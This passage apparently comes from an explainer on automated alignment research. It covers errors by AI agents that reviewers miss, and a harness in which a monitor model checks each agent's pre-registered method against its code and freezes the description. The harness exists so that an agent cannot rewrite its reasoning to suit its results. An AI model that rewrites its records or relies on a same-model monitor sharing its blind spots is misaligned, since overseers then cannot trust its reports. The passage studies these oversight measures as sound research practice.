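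Careful checks can also miss errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a wrong conclusion. In the earlier example, if an agent succeeds 70% of the time and a reviewer misses half its errors, the reviewer would accept a wrong answer in 15% of cases.

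Researchers can make agents' work easier to check by asking for records before it starts. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method before training, including the data, settings and reasons for the approach. A monitor compared the description with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially. The harness then froze the description so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasoning to suit the result. This catches mismatches between the description and the code before they use any GPU time, and a person can read the description without reconstructing the experiment from its code. However, the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it could have missed some of the same mistakes as the agents.
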